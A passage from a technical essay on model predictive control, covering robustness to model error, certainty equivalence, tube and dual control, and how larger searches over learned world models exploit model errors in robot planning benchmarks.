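| Planning online | 72.7% | 91.4% | 96.1% |

The distilled policy takes 21.8 milliseconds per decision, compared with 134 milliseconds for the planner. The planner's delay matters less than it might seem, because the hand keeps following the previous plan while the computer works out the next one. The policy recovers most of the planner's success at the loosest tolerance but falls 32 points short at the tightest. On the real hand, planning reached a 68.6% success rate at the tightest tolerance, compared with 20.9% for undirected play.

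Two differences may explain why Byravan's group lost no performance when they removed the planner. Their policy kept learning from rewards while it imitated the planner, whereas the cube policy only copied choices made inside a learned model. Their planner was also weaker, with 250 candidates and ten steps, so there was less performance to lose by removing it. Better distillation might narrow the gap for the cube, but the experiment does not show by how much.

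Imitation is also harder when several actions are good. A network that minimizes the squared error against a planner learns the average of the planner's choices. That average can fail, just as MPPI's average of two routes around a tree does. He and colleagues saw signs of this in the play policy. A version that always gave the same answer for a given state covered 55% of the possible changes in the cube's orientation, while a version that sampled its answer from a learned distribution covered 84%. The two versions had almost the same error on held-out human play, 0.192 and 0.181. Karg and Lucia avoid this problem because their cost function is convex and has a single best plan for each state.

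Planning adds less when the candidates are all alike or the scores are unreliable. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested planning with models that generate a robot's actions together with predicted camera images. The model proposed 16 action sequences from each of 64 situations in four tasks, and the experimenters ran all 1,024 to the end. A random choice succeeded in 50.2% of cases, and the best learned scoring method raised this to 51.6%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A perfect selector would have reached only 59.4%, because in 51 situations the candidates either all succeeded or all failed. In the other 13, the learned method picked a successful candidate eight times, compared with about seven expected from a random choice.

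Another possible advantage of online planning is that its goal is easy to change. The cube planner takes a new goal by scoring the candidates differently, whereas its distilled copy had to train on many goals in advance. Byravan and colleagues found only small gains from transferring a learned model between tasks, even when the task stayed the same, although people often expect such a model to make new tasks easier because the goal is easy to change. They suspect that without a good proposal the search was too weak to use the model.

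Sacks (2023), in *Learning Novel Strategies for Model Predictive Control by Leveraging Experience*, gives robustness as a further reason to plan online. A drone policy trained in simulation may crash in winds that were not in the simulation, while MPC replans from wherever the wind has pushed the drone. Replanning alone does not explain the difference, because the three-region table gives the same input as the two-step search in every state and so responds to a gust in the same way. Online planning does better only where the stored policy is a poor copy of the planner, or where the model or the goal has changed since training.

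Sacks's own solution keeps the search and stores knowledge of how to search. A network learns from experience how to turn the scores of sampled plans into a better plan and how to choose the starting plan for the next round. In a test on a real quadrotor making abrupt half-turns, this planner used 512 samples, while MPPI used 8,192. Sacks reports that it outperformed both hand-designed planning controllers and policies trained to fly without planning.

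## How feedback corrects a plan made with a wrong model

So far the planner in the standard example has had an exact model. Suppose instead that the true plant is x(next) = 2.2x + u, while the planner still uses x(next) = 2x + u. With an infinite horizon, its best plan from x = 1 is the inputs −1.618, −0.618, −0.236, −0.090 and so on. The table shows the states the plan predicts, the states that result if the controller carries out the plan without measuring again, and the states that result if it measures and replans at every step.

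| Step | State predicted by the plan | Plan followed blindly | New plan at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.60 | 0.11 |

The first input brings the state to 0.58, which is 0.2 higher than planned. Under the blind plan, this error grows by a factor of 2.2 at every step, and the wrong model adds a new error each time. The re-planning controller has the same error after its first input, but its second search starts from the measured 0.58 and returns an input of −0.94 instead of −0.618. Each new plan's prediction of the next state is still off by 0.2 times the current state, but these errors shrink as the state does.

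The controller never corrects the multiplier in its model to 2.2. In Demski's terms, it selects the best plan for an inaccurate model but still controls the real plant. By contrast, the two-step planner without a terminal cost selected perfectly with an exact model, but its state never settled.

The closed-loop factor is the true multiplier minus 1.618, so the plant settles for any true multiplier between 0.62 and 2.62. A plant that settles can still have a high total cost, but the increase is small here. With a true multiplier of 2.2, the total cost from x = 1 is 5.47, about 9% more than the 5.04 that a planner with the right model would achieve.

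The correction also depends on how often the controller measures. If it applies two inputs of each plan before planning again, the state falls to 0.66 of its previous value every two steps and still settles. If it applies three, the state grows by 22% every three steps.

### A push that does not go away

A wrong multiplier has no effect at the target, because 0.2 times zero is zero. A constant push d, however, keeps the state away from the target. If the true plant is x(next) = 2x + u + d, the policy u = −1.618x gives x(next) = 0.382x + d, and the state settles at 1.62d. Planning again doesn't help, because every search wrongly assumes there is no push.

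The controller can correct for the push by including it in the model and estimating it. After each step, the controller compares the measured state with the prediction, attributes the difference to the push, and adds an input that cancels the estimated push. Suppose the push is d = 0.1 and the plant starts at zero. Without an estimate, the state goes to 0.1, 0.138 and 0.153, and settles at 0.162. With one, it goes to 0.1, 0.038 and 0.015, and settles at zero. Engineers call this method *offset-free MPC*.

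The controller's estimate of the disturbance need not be correct. If the multiplier is 2.2 as well, the estimated push wrongly includes the extra 0.2x, and the state still ends at zero. In general, the controlled quantities reach their targets exactly, whatever process produces the measurements, if the controller estimates as many constant disturbances as it has measurements, the plant settles, and no limit is active where it settles.

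The number of disturbance estimates affects whether the controller can return the plant to its targets. In a standard textbook exercise, a controller adjusts a chemical reactor's coolant temperature and outflow to hold its concentration and liquid level at their targets. It measures both of these and the reactor's temperature. When the inflow rises by 10% without the controller's knowledge, a design with two disturbance estimates leaves all three measurements off target. With a suitable third estimate, the concentration and level return exactly to their targets, and only the temperature stays off.

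### When ignoring uncertainty costs nothing

*Certainty equivalence* means planning as if the best current estimate were the truth. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright observe that most industrial algorithms ignore disturbances, so most industrial MPC works this way.

This is optimal for one class of problems. Suppose a random push w with mean zero and variance σ² acts on the standard example at every step. The expected value of 4.236(2x + u + w)² is 4.236(2x + u)² + 4.236σ². The last term doesn't depend on u, so the best input is still −1.618x.

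The *separation theorem* extends this to noisy measurements. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, Gaussian noise and no limits, the optimal controller has two parts that engineers can design separately. An estimator called the Kalman filter computes the mean of the state given all measurements so far, and the usual gain then multiplies this estimate as if it were the exact state.

When the pushes and the measurement noise in the standard example both have variance 1, the Kalman filter predicts the next state with the model, then moves 81% of the way from the prediction to the new measurement. This weight depends on the variance P of the prediction error, which follows the recursion P(next) = 1 + 4P/(1 + P). The same recursion gave the value function, so P settles at 4.236 and the weight is 4.236/5.236, or 81%. Measurement noise raises the average cost per step from 4.2 with exact measurements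 to 15.3, but no other way of choosing inputs would lower it.

This result does not always hold when the input is limited. According to *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014), certainty equivalence remains optimal for a constrained linear plant if the horizon is one step, but for longer horizons it is optimal only in part of the state space. A random push adds a constant to a quadratic cost. But if some pushes would drive a later input to its limit and others would not, the later cost is no longer a single quadratic function, and the best input depends on how large the pushes are.

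### The price of a slightly wrong model

Designers usually have to estimate the model from data. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove that if a designer fits a linear model and treats it as true, the extra cost grows with the square of the model error, as long as the error is small. This holds whether the measurements are exact or noisy.

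The standard example follows this pattern closely. This time the plant really does double its state, and the model is wrong.

| Multiplier in the model | Gain K | Cost on the true plant | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.618 | 4.236 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1.727 | 4.303 | 0.067 |
| 2.2 | 1.836 | 4.491 | 0.255 |
| 2.4 | 2.054 | 5.232 | 0.996 |

Each time the model error doubles, the extra cost roughly quadruples. As the completed square in the section on optimal control shows, the extra cost is 5.236 times the sum of the squared departures from the best policy. A small model error shifts the gain by a proportional amount, so the extra cost depends on the square of that shift.

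The error of a fitted model typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. The extra cost grows with the square of that error, so it shrinks as one over the number of samples. Ten times as much data cuts the extra cost to about a tenth.

The guarantee no longer holds when the model error is large enough to threaten stability. If the model's multiplier is 1.41 or less, the planner chooses a gain of at most 1, and the true plant never settles. Mania and colleagues compare their result with an earlier method by Dean and colleagues, which designs the controller to work for every plant within the estimated error. That robust controller's loss is guaranteed to shrink only in proportion to the error, but the guarantee covers larger errors. Robust design therefore suits a rough model, while certainty equivalence does better once the model is good.

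### What theorists can prove for nonlinear plants

Rawlings's lecture slides *Nonlinear model predictive control* (2025) extend the stability proof for MPC to plants with small disturbances. The original proof compares each new plan with the old one shifted by one step. With a small disturbance, the shifted plan starts from a slightly different state than predicted, but its cost changes only a little because the cost of a fixed plan varies continuously with its starting state.

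The earlier two-step planner with terminal cost 5x² shows how much room there is for model error. From x = 1, its plan has a cost of 4.25 and predicts a next state of 0.375, from which the shifted plan would have a cost of 0.61. If the true multiplier is 2.2, the next state is 0.575 instead. From there, keeping the old second input and then applying the safe input gives a cost of 2.10, still far below 4.25, and a new search lowers the cost to 1.41.

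The stage cost is small close to the target, so a disturbance can outweigh the decrease. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the state reaches a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on how large the disturbances are.

*On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a wide class of nonlinear plants, even if each search returns only a plan no worse than its warm start. The model and costs must be continuous, and limits on the state must be soft, meaning the planner can violate them at a penalty. The terminal set consists of all states whose terminal cost is below some threshold. The safe input moves any state on the edge of such a set strictly inside it, so a slightly displaced plan still ends in the set. The theorem guarantees that the controller tolerates disturbances up to some positive size, but it does not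 give a number.

Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, study planners that have no special terminal cost and whose model has the right form but the wrong parameters. They bound the ratio between the planner's total cost and that of an ideal controller with an exact model of the plant and an infinite horizon. A longer horizon improves this bound when the planner's model is exact. When the model is wrong, they can calculate the horizon with the best guarantee, but they recommend it only as a rough starting point for tuning.

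In bounds of this kind, model error accumulates along the plan, so the permitted error generally shrinks as the horizon grows. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tracking the error only over the first part of the plan. By then, a good plan has brought the state close to the target, where little cost remains. The resulting error tolerance holds for all horizons above a minimum length, including infinite ones.

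They test the theorem on an inverted pendulum. The model is a numerical approximation of the pendulum's equations, and its error is about 1.5 millionths of the combined size of the state and input. Their theorem guarantees stability for every horizon of 45 steps or more, while the theorem by Liu and colleagues covers only a small range of horizons.

Both theorems assume that the model is exact at the target, which is true when the error is a wrong multiplier but not when it is a constant push. Their guarantees are also very conservative. Moldenhauer's formulas guarantee stability for the pendulum only up to an error of a few millionths, whereas the standard example's policy tolerates a multiplier that is 30% too high. The theorems also take the model's error as given, but a search can favor the plans on which the model is most wrong, as the next section discusses.

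### Controllers that tolerate no error at all

Some planners that are stable with an exact model fail under any disturbance, however small. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) gives several examples. According to Allan and colleagues' summary of the result, this cannot happen to linear plants with quadratic costs and linear limits. A conference paper by Grimm's group, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the failures to state limits, or to terminal constraints combined with short horizons.

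Andrew Teel, a member of the group, published an example in 2004 that is easy to check by hand. The state is a pair (x₁, x₂), r is its distance from the target (0, 0), and the input u lies between −1 and 1:

x₁(next) = x₁ · (1 − u)  and  x₂(next) = r · u

The planner looks two steps ahead, and its plan must end exactly at the target. If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that works is an input of 1 followed by an input of 0. If x₁ is zero, an input of 0 reaches the target in one step. From (1, 1) the plant moves to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0).

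If 0.001 is now added to both variables at each step, x₁ is 0.001 after the first step, so the only allowed plan is again 1 followed by 0. The controller applies the 1 again, and does the same at every later step. It never applies the 0 that would complete the plan, and x₂ grows by more than 0.001 per step forever.

Feedback causes this failure. If the controller had carried out its first plan without measuring, the plant would have ended at (0.002, 0.001). The fault is in the controller's design rather than the plant, because a constant input of one half shrinks the distance to the target by at least 29% per step. With that input, small pushes would only keep the state slightly away from zero.

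### Planning with later measurements in mind

Ordinary MPC plans without accounting for possible prediction errors or for the new measurements the controller will take before choosing its later inputs. Accounting for the errors but not the measurements can make the planner worse.

Suppose a vehicle must pass through one of two gates. Exactly one is open, each with probability one half, and the driver can see which from a junction on the way. The trip takes 2 minutes through the open gate, 11 minutes if the driver tries the closed gate first, and 5 minutes by a detour around both. A planner that weighs both possibilities but has to fix its whole route in advance expects the route through the junction to take 6.5 minutes, so it chooses the detour. A planner that assumes the left gate is open drives to the junction, sees the gates, plans again and finishes in 2 minutes. It gets the best result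 despite its worse reasoning because its route leads to the junction, where it can see which gate is open. A planner that searches over policies would find "go to the junction, then take the open gate", and its calculation would include the benefit of seeing the gates.

The same gap appears in *min-max MPC*, which minimizes the cost under the worst disturbance within a known range. Suppose the standard example starts from zero, with a push between −1 and 1 at each step, and the cost is the distance from zero after two steps. For any fixed pair of inputs, the worst case is at least 3, because the first push doubles before the second arrives. A policy can measure the state after the first push and apply −2 times that value, which cancels the first push and reduces the worst case to 1.

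Limits on the state widen the gap between a fixed sequence and a feedback policy. Suppose the state has to stay between −2 and 2 and each push is at most 0.2. Under a fixed sequence, four steps of pushes can move the state by 0.2 · (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 3 in either direction, so no four-step sequence can respect the limits for every possible push, whatever the starting state. Under the policy u = −1.618x, the pushes never move the state by more than 0.32.

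Searching over policies takes a lot of computation, because a policy needs an input for every state that might occur. For a linear plant with convex costs and limits, the search only has to consider the extreme disturbances. But even with just two of these at each step, a ten-step plan becomes a branching tree with 1,023 inputs to choose instead of ten.

*Tube MPC* is a cheaper compromise. The designer fixes a simple feedback rule in advance, and the planner searches only for an ordinary sequence that ignores the pushes. Let z be the planned state and v the planned input. The controller applies

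u = v − 1.618(x − z)

so the gap between the real and the planned state shrinks by a factor of 0.382 at each step before the next push adds to it. If no push exceeds 0.1, the gap stays below 0.162. The real state therefore always lies in a band, the tube, around the planned one.

The planner only has to leave room for the tube, so the search is about as hard as in ordinary MPC. If the true limits are 2 for the state and 1 for the input, the plan must stay within 1.838 and 0.738, because the feedback may need up to 0.262 of the input. In this example the plant can start almost anywhere up to 0.9. No controller could handle a start above 0.9, because a steady push of 0.1 would drive the state away even at full input.

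The feedback rule has to suit the size of the pushes. When they exceed 0.38, the gain of 1.618 leaves no input for the plan, but a gain of 2 works for pushes up to 0.5. The guarantee also fails if a push falls outside the assumed range. For pushes with no upper bound, designers use *stochastic MPC*, which keeps the system within its limits with a chosen probability.

Dennstädt combines funnel MPC with a feedback rule that uses no model. The rule needs only the output, its derivatives and some general properties of the plant, and it keeps the output within the allowed band even if the MPC model has the wrong structure. On its own, the rule cannot look ahead and may apply very large inputs when the error nears the edge of the band. The MPC planner reduces the need for these inputs, and a learning component can improve the planner's model from measurements.

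Liu and colleagues note, however, that robust MPC's caution often makes it less attractive than certainty equivalence, which is simpler and needs less computation.

### Acting in order to learn

Tube MPC relies on later measurements but doesn't choose inputs to make them more informative. In the problem covered by the separation theorem, choosing inputs this way wouldn't help, because the inputs don't appear in the recursion for the estimate's variance. In most other problems, an input can change how much information later measurements provide. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this *dual control*, because each input both steers the plant and provides information about it.

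Suppose the standard example becomes x(next) = 2x + bu, where b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of b is zero, so a planner that uses this average as the true value predicts that its input has no effect. It applies zero input, so the state doubles at every step and the measurements give no information about b.

A tiny input would have been enough to reveal b. From x = 1, an input of 0.01 leads to 2.01 or 1.99, depending on b. Once the controller knows b, its remaining total is 4.236 times the square of its state. The expected total is 17.94 + 5.236u², where u is the size of the test input, so a smaller test gives a lower total.

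A controller that assumes b = +1 and applies −1.618 also learns b, but only as a side effect and at an expected cost of 31.7. Dual control chooses how much extra cost to accept in order to learn b. If each step also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a test input of 0.1 identifies the sign of b correctly 84% of the time. A test input of 0.3 identifies it correctly 99.9% of the time and adds about 0.47 to the cost.

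To calculate the best test exactly, the planner has to apply Bellman's recursion to the controller's information about the unknown parameters as well as to the state. Here that adds one variable, the probability that b is +1. With many unknown parameters, the table becomes too large to compute, so engineers use approximations.

One approximation is to add random noise to the inputs and refit the model from time to time. Mania and colleagues show that for linear plants with quadratic costs, this method combined with certainty equivalence is nearly optimal in the long run. The total extra cost after T steps grows roughly as the square root of T, whereas an earlier analysis based on the robust controller gave T to the power 2/3. Over a million steps, that is about 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Planning each test carefully therefore matters most when the controller has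 little time to learn or a mistake would be serious.

A planner can also avoid actions that would make the robot's state harder to estimate. *Control with Spatial World Models* (Kayalıbay, 2024) describes one such method, *filter-aware MPC*. In one simulated task, a robot has to get from one room to another through one of two corridors, and its camera images are corrupted in the left one. Ordinary MPC chooses the left corridor because it plans as if the robot's position will always be known. Filter-aware MPC avoids that corridor by using a learned function that predicts how well the robot's state can be tracked from each position. In another test, with a simulated two-jointed arm, ordinary MPC moved the arm into a region without observations and lost track of it.

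## When more search makes the plan worse

The wrong models in the previous section had one simple error, such as a multiplier that is off by 0.2. A model fitted to data is often accurate for most inputs and badly wrong for a few. A planner keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted cost, so it favors good plans but also plans whose cost the model underestimates. A longer search finds more of both.

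Suppose the standard example is at x = 1 and the planner picks one input from random draws between −3 and 3, with the exact value function 4.236x² as terminal cost. The best input is −1.618, at a cost of 4.236. Suppose also that the model is wrong for inputs between 1 and 1.006, where it predicts a total cost of 3 although the real cost is about 40. One draw in a thousand falls in this range on average.

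| Candidates | Chance of drawing a faulty input | Average predicted cost of the choice | Average real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.5 | 26.9 |
| 9,000 | 99.99% | 3.0 | 40.1 |

With more search, the predicted cost falls while the real cost rises, an effect researchers call *model exploitation*. The fault in the model changes its average prediction by only about 0.1%, so a test on random inputs would rarely reveal it.

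### The optimizer's curse

When a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimation errors are small and purely random. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied this effect in business decisions. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes its example of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the expected shortfall is 0.85. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some simulated figures but kept the finding that the shortfall shrinks as the true values lie further apart.

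Their remedy is to use Bayesian methods to pull each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the adjustment halves the distance between the estimate and that expectation. When all the options have the same prior expectation and equally reliable estimates, the adjustment changes every score in the same way, so the choice stays the same. It can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others.

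For planners, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, limit how much this can cost. They write the predicted cost of each of N candidates as its real cost plus an error. On average, the real cost of the candidate with the lowest predicted cost exceeds that of the truly best candidate by at most

2σ√(2 log N)

where σ is the scale of the errors and log is the natural logarithm. The bound has four assumptions:

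- The errors average zero.
- Large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
- The errors are independent of the real costs.
- The set of candidates does not depend on the errors.

The chosen candidate's predicted cost is no higher than that of the truly best one, so the loss is at most the best one's error minus the chosen one's error. The largest and smallest of N such errors each average at most σ√(2 log N) away from zero, so the average loss is at most twice that. The same assumptions allow a bound half as large, because which candidate is truly best does not depend on the errors, so its error averages zero. An error that all candidates share cancels out, so σ only has to cover the differences between their errors.

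If these assumptions held, a longer search would do little harm, because going from 300 candidates to 9,000 raises the bound by only 26%. The faulty model above breaks the second assumption. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.2, which gives a bound of about 10 at 9,000 candidates, but the actual loss is 36 because the one rare error is so large.

CEM also breaks the last assumption, because it repeatedly redraws its candidates around the best few. Those few include candidates that the model overrates, so the next round draws more candidates near them, where the model's errors are likely to be similar. After several rounds, the candidates come from a region selected partly because of those errors, and the errors there no longer average zero. MPPI has the same problem when it repeats its updates. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the bound as a prediction to test, not a guarantee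 for real planners.

### A search that loses problems it had solved

They and several other groups have tested this on *latent world models*. Such a model turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called its latent state, and predicts how an action changes it. To plan, the user supplies a goal image, and the search looks for actions whose predicted final latent state is as close as possible to that of the goal image. DINO-WM uses an existing image encoder, unchanged. LeWM (LeWorldModel) learns a small encoder and a predictor together. JEPA-WM comes from a study that compared many designs of this kind.

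Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM on these models with its usual settings of 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. After every round they carried out the current plan in a simulator, from the same start. In DINO-WM's Wall task, an agent must pass through a door in a wall to reach its goal. Over 148 problems, the plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling while the real cost rose from round 11 onward, so the later rounds improved the planner as a selector, in Demski's terms, but made it worse as a controller.

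They then counted the problems that some round had solved but the final plan failed, across 13 combinations of model, task and planner (CEM or MPPI). In seven combinations, which included both planners and all three models, the final plan failed between 14% and 68% of the problems already solved. In the other six, it failed at most 8%. With CEM on DINO-WM, it failed 52% on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze, so the damage depends heavily on the task and the model.

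The model's own output barely helps predict whether a plan will fail. On Wall, when a plan that worked was compared with one that failed, the working plan had the lower predicted cost only 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The predicted final states of failing plans also looked realistic, since all but one were as close to the training data as real images are.

The cause on Wall was an error in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicted that an action would change the agent's position by half the true distance, and the search chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

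### Reading the actions back

Their main fix needs no corrected data. They train a small network, called an *inverse-dynamics model*, to infer the action that led from one state to the next. During planning, this network infers actions from each candidate's predicted states, and the planner penalizes the candidate if these differ from its planned actions. A plan that relies on a model error often incurs this penalty, because its actions do not fit the motion that the model predicts for them.

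These models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same state. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. On the TwoRoom task, a network trained to infer the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

| Success rate | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, one plan | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM with the check, one plan | 76% | 79% | 81% |
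| CEM, re-planning | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| CEM with the check, re-planning | 89% | 81% | 87% |

The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time and raised MPPI's success on JEPA-WM's Wall task from 56% to 94%. It did not help planners that rarely lost solved problems, and on JEPA-WM's PushT task, success fell from 67% to 52%. Designers should therefore measure how often a planner loses solved problems before adding the check.

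### Was the good plan missing, or ranked too low?

A planner can also fail because its search never tried a good plan. Jia and colleagues distinguish the two cases using tasks with a known solution, usually the actions from a recorded demonstration. After each failure, they score this solution with the planner's own cost function. If the solution scores better than every recorded candidate, they call the failure a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the solution if the search had found it. Otherwise they call it a *scoring failure*, because at least one candidate scored as well as or better than the solution.

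On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, they also executed 900 of CEM's candidate plans for each of 64 practice tasks. CEM failed 20 tasks. Choosing perfectly among the 900 candidates would have solved only three of those, and in the other 17 the known solution scored better than every candidate. On 96 official test episodes, 29 of the 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of the 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures.

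Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, gave the opposite result. None of the 67 failures with DINO-WM or the 85 with JEPA-WM was a search failure. With DINO-WM, the known solution had a real cost of zero but a median predicted cost of 0.58, against 0.32 for CEM's choice. The cost function itself was sound. It scored a success better than a failure 94% of the time when applied to the image the simulator actually reached, but only 54% of the time when applied to the model's predictions.

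They then quadrupled the number of candidates per round.

| | PushT, DINO-WM | PushT, JEPA-WM | Metaworld, DINO-WM | Metaworld, JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 96 | 96 | 112 | 112 |
| Solved, normal search | 62 | 68 | 45 | 27 |
| Solved, larger search | 70 | 70 | 43 | 34 |
| Correlation between changes in predicted and real cost | 0.51 | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but these reductions did not carry over to the real cost. JEPA-WM's gain of seven tasks could be due to chance, as could its difference in correlation between PushT and Metaworld, so the DINO-WM result is better supported.

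A larger CEM search also looks in different places, so a second test changed only the number of options. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, 30 action sequences were taken from demonstrations and all of them were carried out. At least one sequence worked in 95% of the tasks. DINO-WM's choice succeeded in 45% of tasks with one sequence available, 54% with five and 50% with all 30. Choosing by the same cost function applied to the real outcomes succeeded in 80%.

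The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Storing DINO-WM's predictor with less numerical precision raised the share of scoring failures on PushT from 22% to 80% at six bits and 100% at three bits. On Wall, 19 of 25 DINO-WM failures were classified as search failures, while Tian and colleagues traced many lost problems on that task to a model error. Both findings can be true, because a search failure shows only that the cost favoured one known solution, and the model may still have misjudged other candidates.

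### Staying close to the data

World models are most accurate near their training data, so one remedy is to keep the search there. The crudest version clips every action to the range in the data. In Tian's tests, this raised success on Wall from 39% to 52% but lowered it slightly on Cube and TwoRoom. Even with clipping, the model can mispredict a sequence made up entirely of ordinary actions.

Jia and colleagues instead retrieved demonstrations whose start and end resembled the current task. Starting CEM from these raised the number of tasks it solved with DINO-WM from 45 to 88 of 112 on Metaworld, and from 62 to 80 of 96 on PushT. On the 168 new Metaworld tasks, they also averaged the 30 nearest demonstrations and carried out the result without using the model. This solved 127 tasks, compared with 84 when DINO-WM chose among the same 30. Averaging did badly where the path has to be precise.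 On Wall it solved three of 64 tasks, because the demonstrations pass through the door at different times. Averaging also depends on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and without that information it solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks.

A network can supply plans that resemble the data, so that the model only has to compare them. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) tested this with a simulated ant robot in a maze, where the usual planner improves its plans by gradient descent. The real error of those plans fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps and was 23.4 after ninety, while the predicted error kept falling. The model picked the best of eight plans from this search 12% of the time, which is chance, and the best of eight plans from a network trained on recorded movements 22% of the time. Choosing among 100 of the network's plans, with no further optimization, gave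 an average error of 20.2, lower than the gradient search at any length tested.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) also starts the search from a learned plan, but adds a second measure of how well a plan reaches the goal. A separate network decodes the predicted state into quantities such as positions, which must also match the goal. A plan that exploits an error in one measure must still satisfy the other. Across four tasks with LeWM, average success rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The system also replaces CEM with a gradient method and limits the final actions, so the gain does not come from the starting plan alone.

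### Uncertainty penalties and retraining

Another remedy is to train several models and penalize plans on which they disagree. Like the Bayesian adjustment, this lowers the ranking of options whose estimates are least reliable. Tian and colleagues tried it on Wall with five predictors. Success rose from 39% to 61%, less than the 76% from reading the actions back, probably because all five predictors learned from the same faulty positions. When models share a mistake, they agree with one another, so the penalty doesn't catch it.

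Retraining on the planner's own trajectories seems the most direct cure. The designer carries out the plans, records what really happens and adds the recordings to the training data. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, did this for DINO-WM with a gradient-descent planner. Success rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze but stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. They also tried *adversarial training*, which slightly changes the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error and trains on the result. With this method, success reached 98% on PointMaze, 92% on PushT and 96% on Wall. They conclude that the main problem was the many small dips in the cost function, where gradient descent could get stuck, rather than missing data, and that adversarial training smoothed out the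 dips.

Retraining also requires carrying out bad plans, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real robot. Adversarial training needs only the existing recordings.

The same study found almost no gap between CEM's predicted and real cost on PointMaze, and suggests that sampling is more robust to model error than gradient descent. Tian's results agree on PointMaze, where CEM still solved all 50 problems it had solved earlier, but not on Wall.

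Designers can also train the model to tell actions apart. A model that predicts no change has a low prediction error, because little changes between two camera images, but it gives every plan the same score. In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model so that a network could recover each action from the predicted change, much like Tian's check but applied during training. On Cube problems with difficult starting positions, success rose from 3.7% to 52.0%. The average prediction error was a poor guide to success. A better guide was how much worse the candidates CEM kept performed, when carried out, than the best ones available.

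### What re-planning repairs

Re-planning can recover from a bad plan if the model error that caused it does not recur. Suppose the model in the standard example is wrong only near x = 1. The planner applies an input of about 1, and the state goes to 3. The next search finds the correct input there, −4.85, and the state settles after a total cost of about 40. If the model has the same error at every state, every search returns an input of about 1, and the state goes to 3, 7, 15 and so on.

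Re-planning helped much more on Wall than on Cube. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan, made from where the first ended, raised this to 88%. On Cube, re-planning raised CEM's success only from 64% to 70%, whereas the action check raised it to 79% with a single plan.

Re-planning also does not fix a search that keeps missing good plans. Jia and colleagues ran 65 PushT tasks, searching again after every step. In 17 of them, a retrieved demonstration scored better than all of CEM's candidates at least once. Ordinary re-planning failed 12 of these 17 tasks, while a planner that could also choose the demonstrations solved all 17. In the ant maze, three runs with re-planning solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the same 50 tasks. Together they solved 92%, and almost half the tasks succeeded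 in some runs and failed in others, so success depended partly on the random starting plans.

An error in the cost function is worse, because it affects every search in the same way. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom, where re-planning solved 94% of problems with the goal 25 steps away but only 26% with the goal 100 steps away. The predictions were still good after 75 steps. The problem was the planner's cost, which is the distance between latent states. It stopped rising once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and fell slightly beyond 120, so moving away could lower the cost. Of the 37 failures, 26 ended farther from the goal than they had started.

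Singh kept the same model but replaced this cost with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images. Success at 100 steps rose from 26% to 98%. With LeWM's originally released weights, the learned estimate raised success only from 14% to 34%, while a simpler cost, the distance between positions decoded from the latent states, raised it to 70%. Singh attributes the smaller gain to this model's predicted states drifting away from real ones, since the learned estimate is unreliable on states unlike its training data.

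## From holding a setpoint to optimizing an open-ended objective

Singh's planner failed because its cost was a poor measure of the distance to the goal. Many objectives, such as profit or energy use, don't measure the distance to anything.

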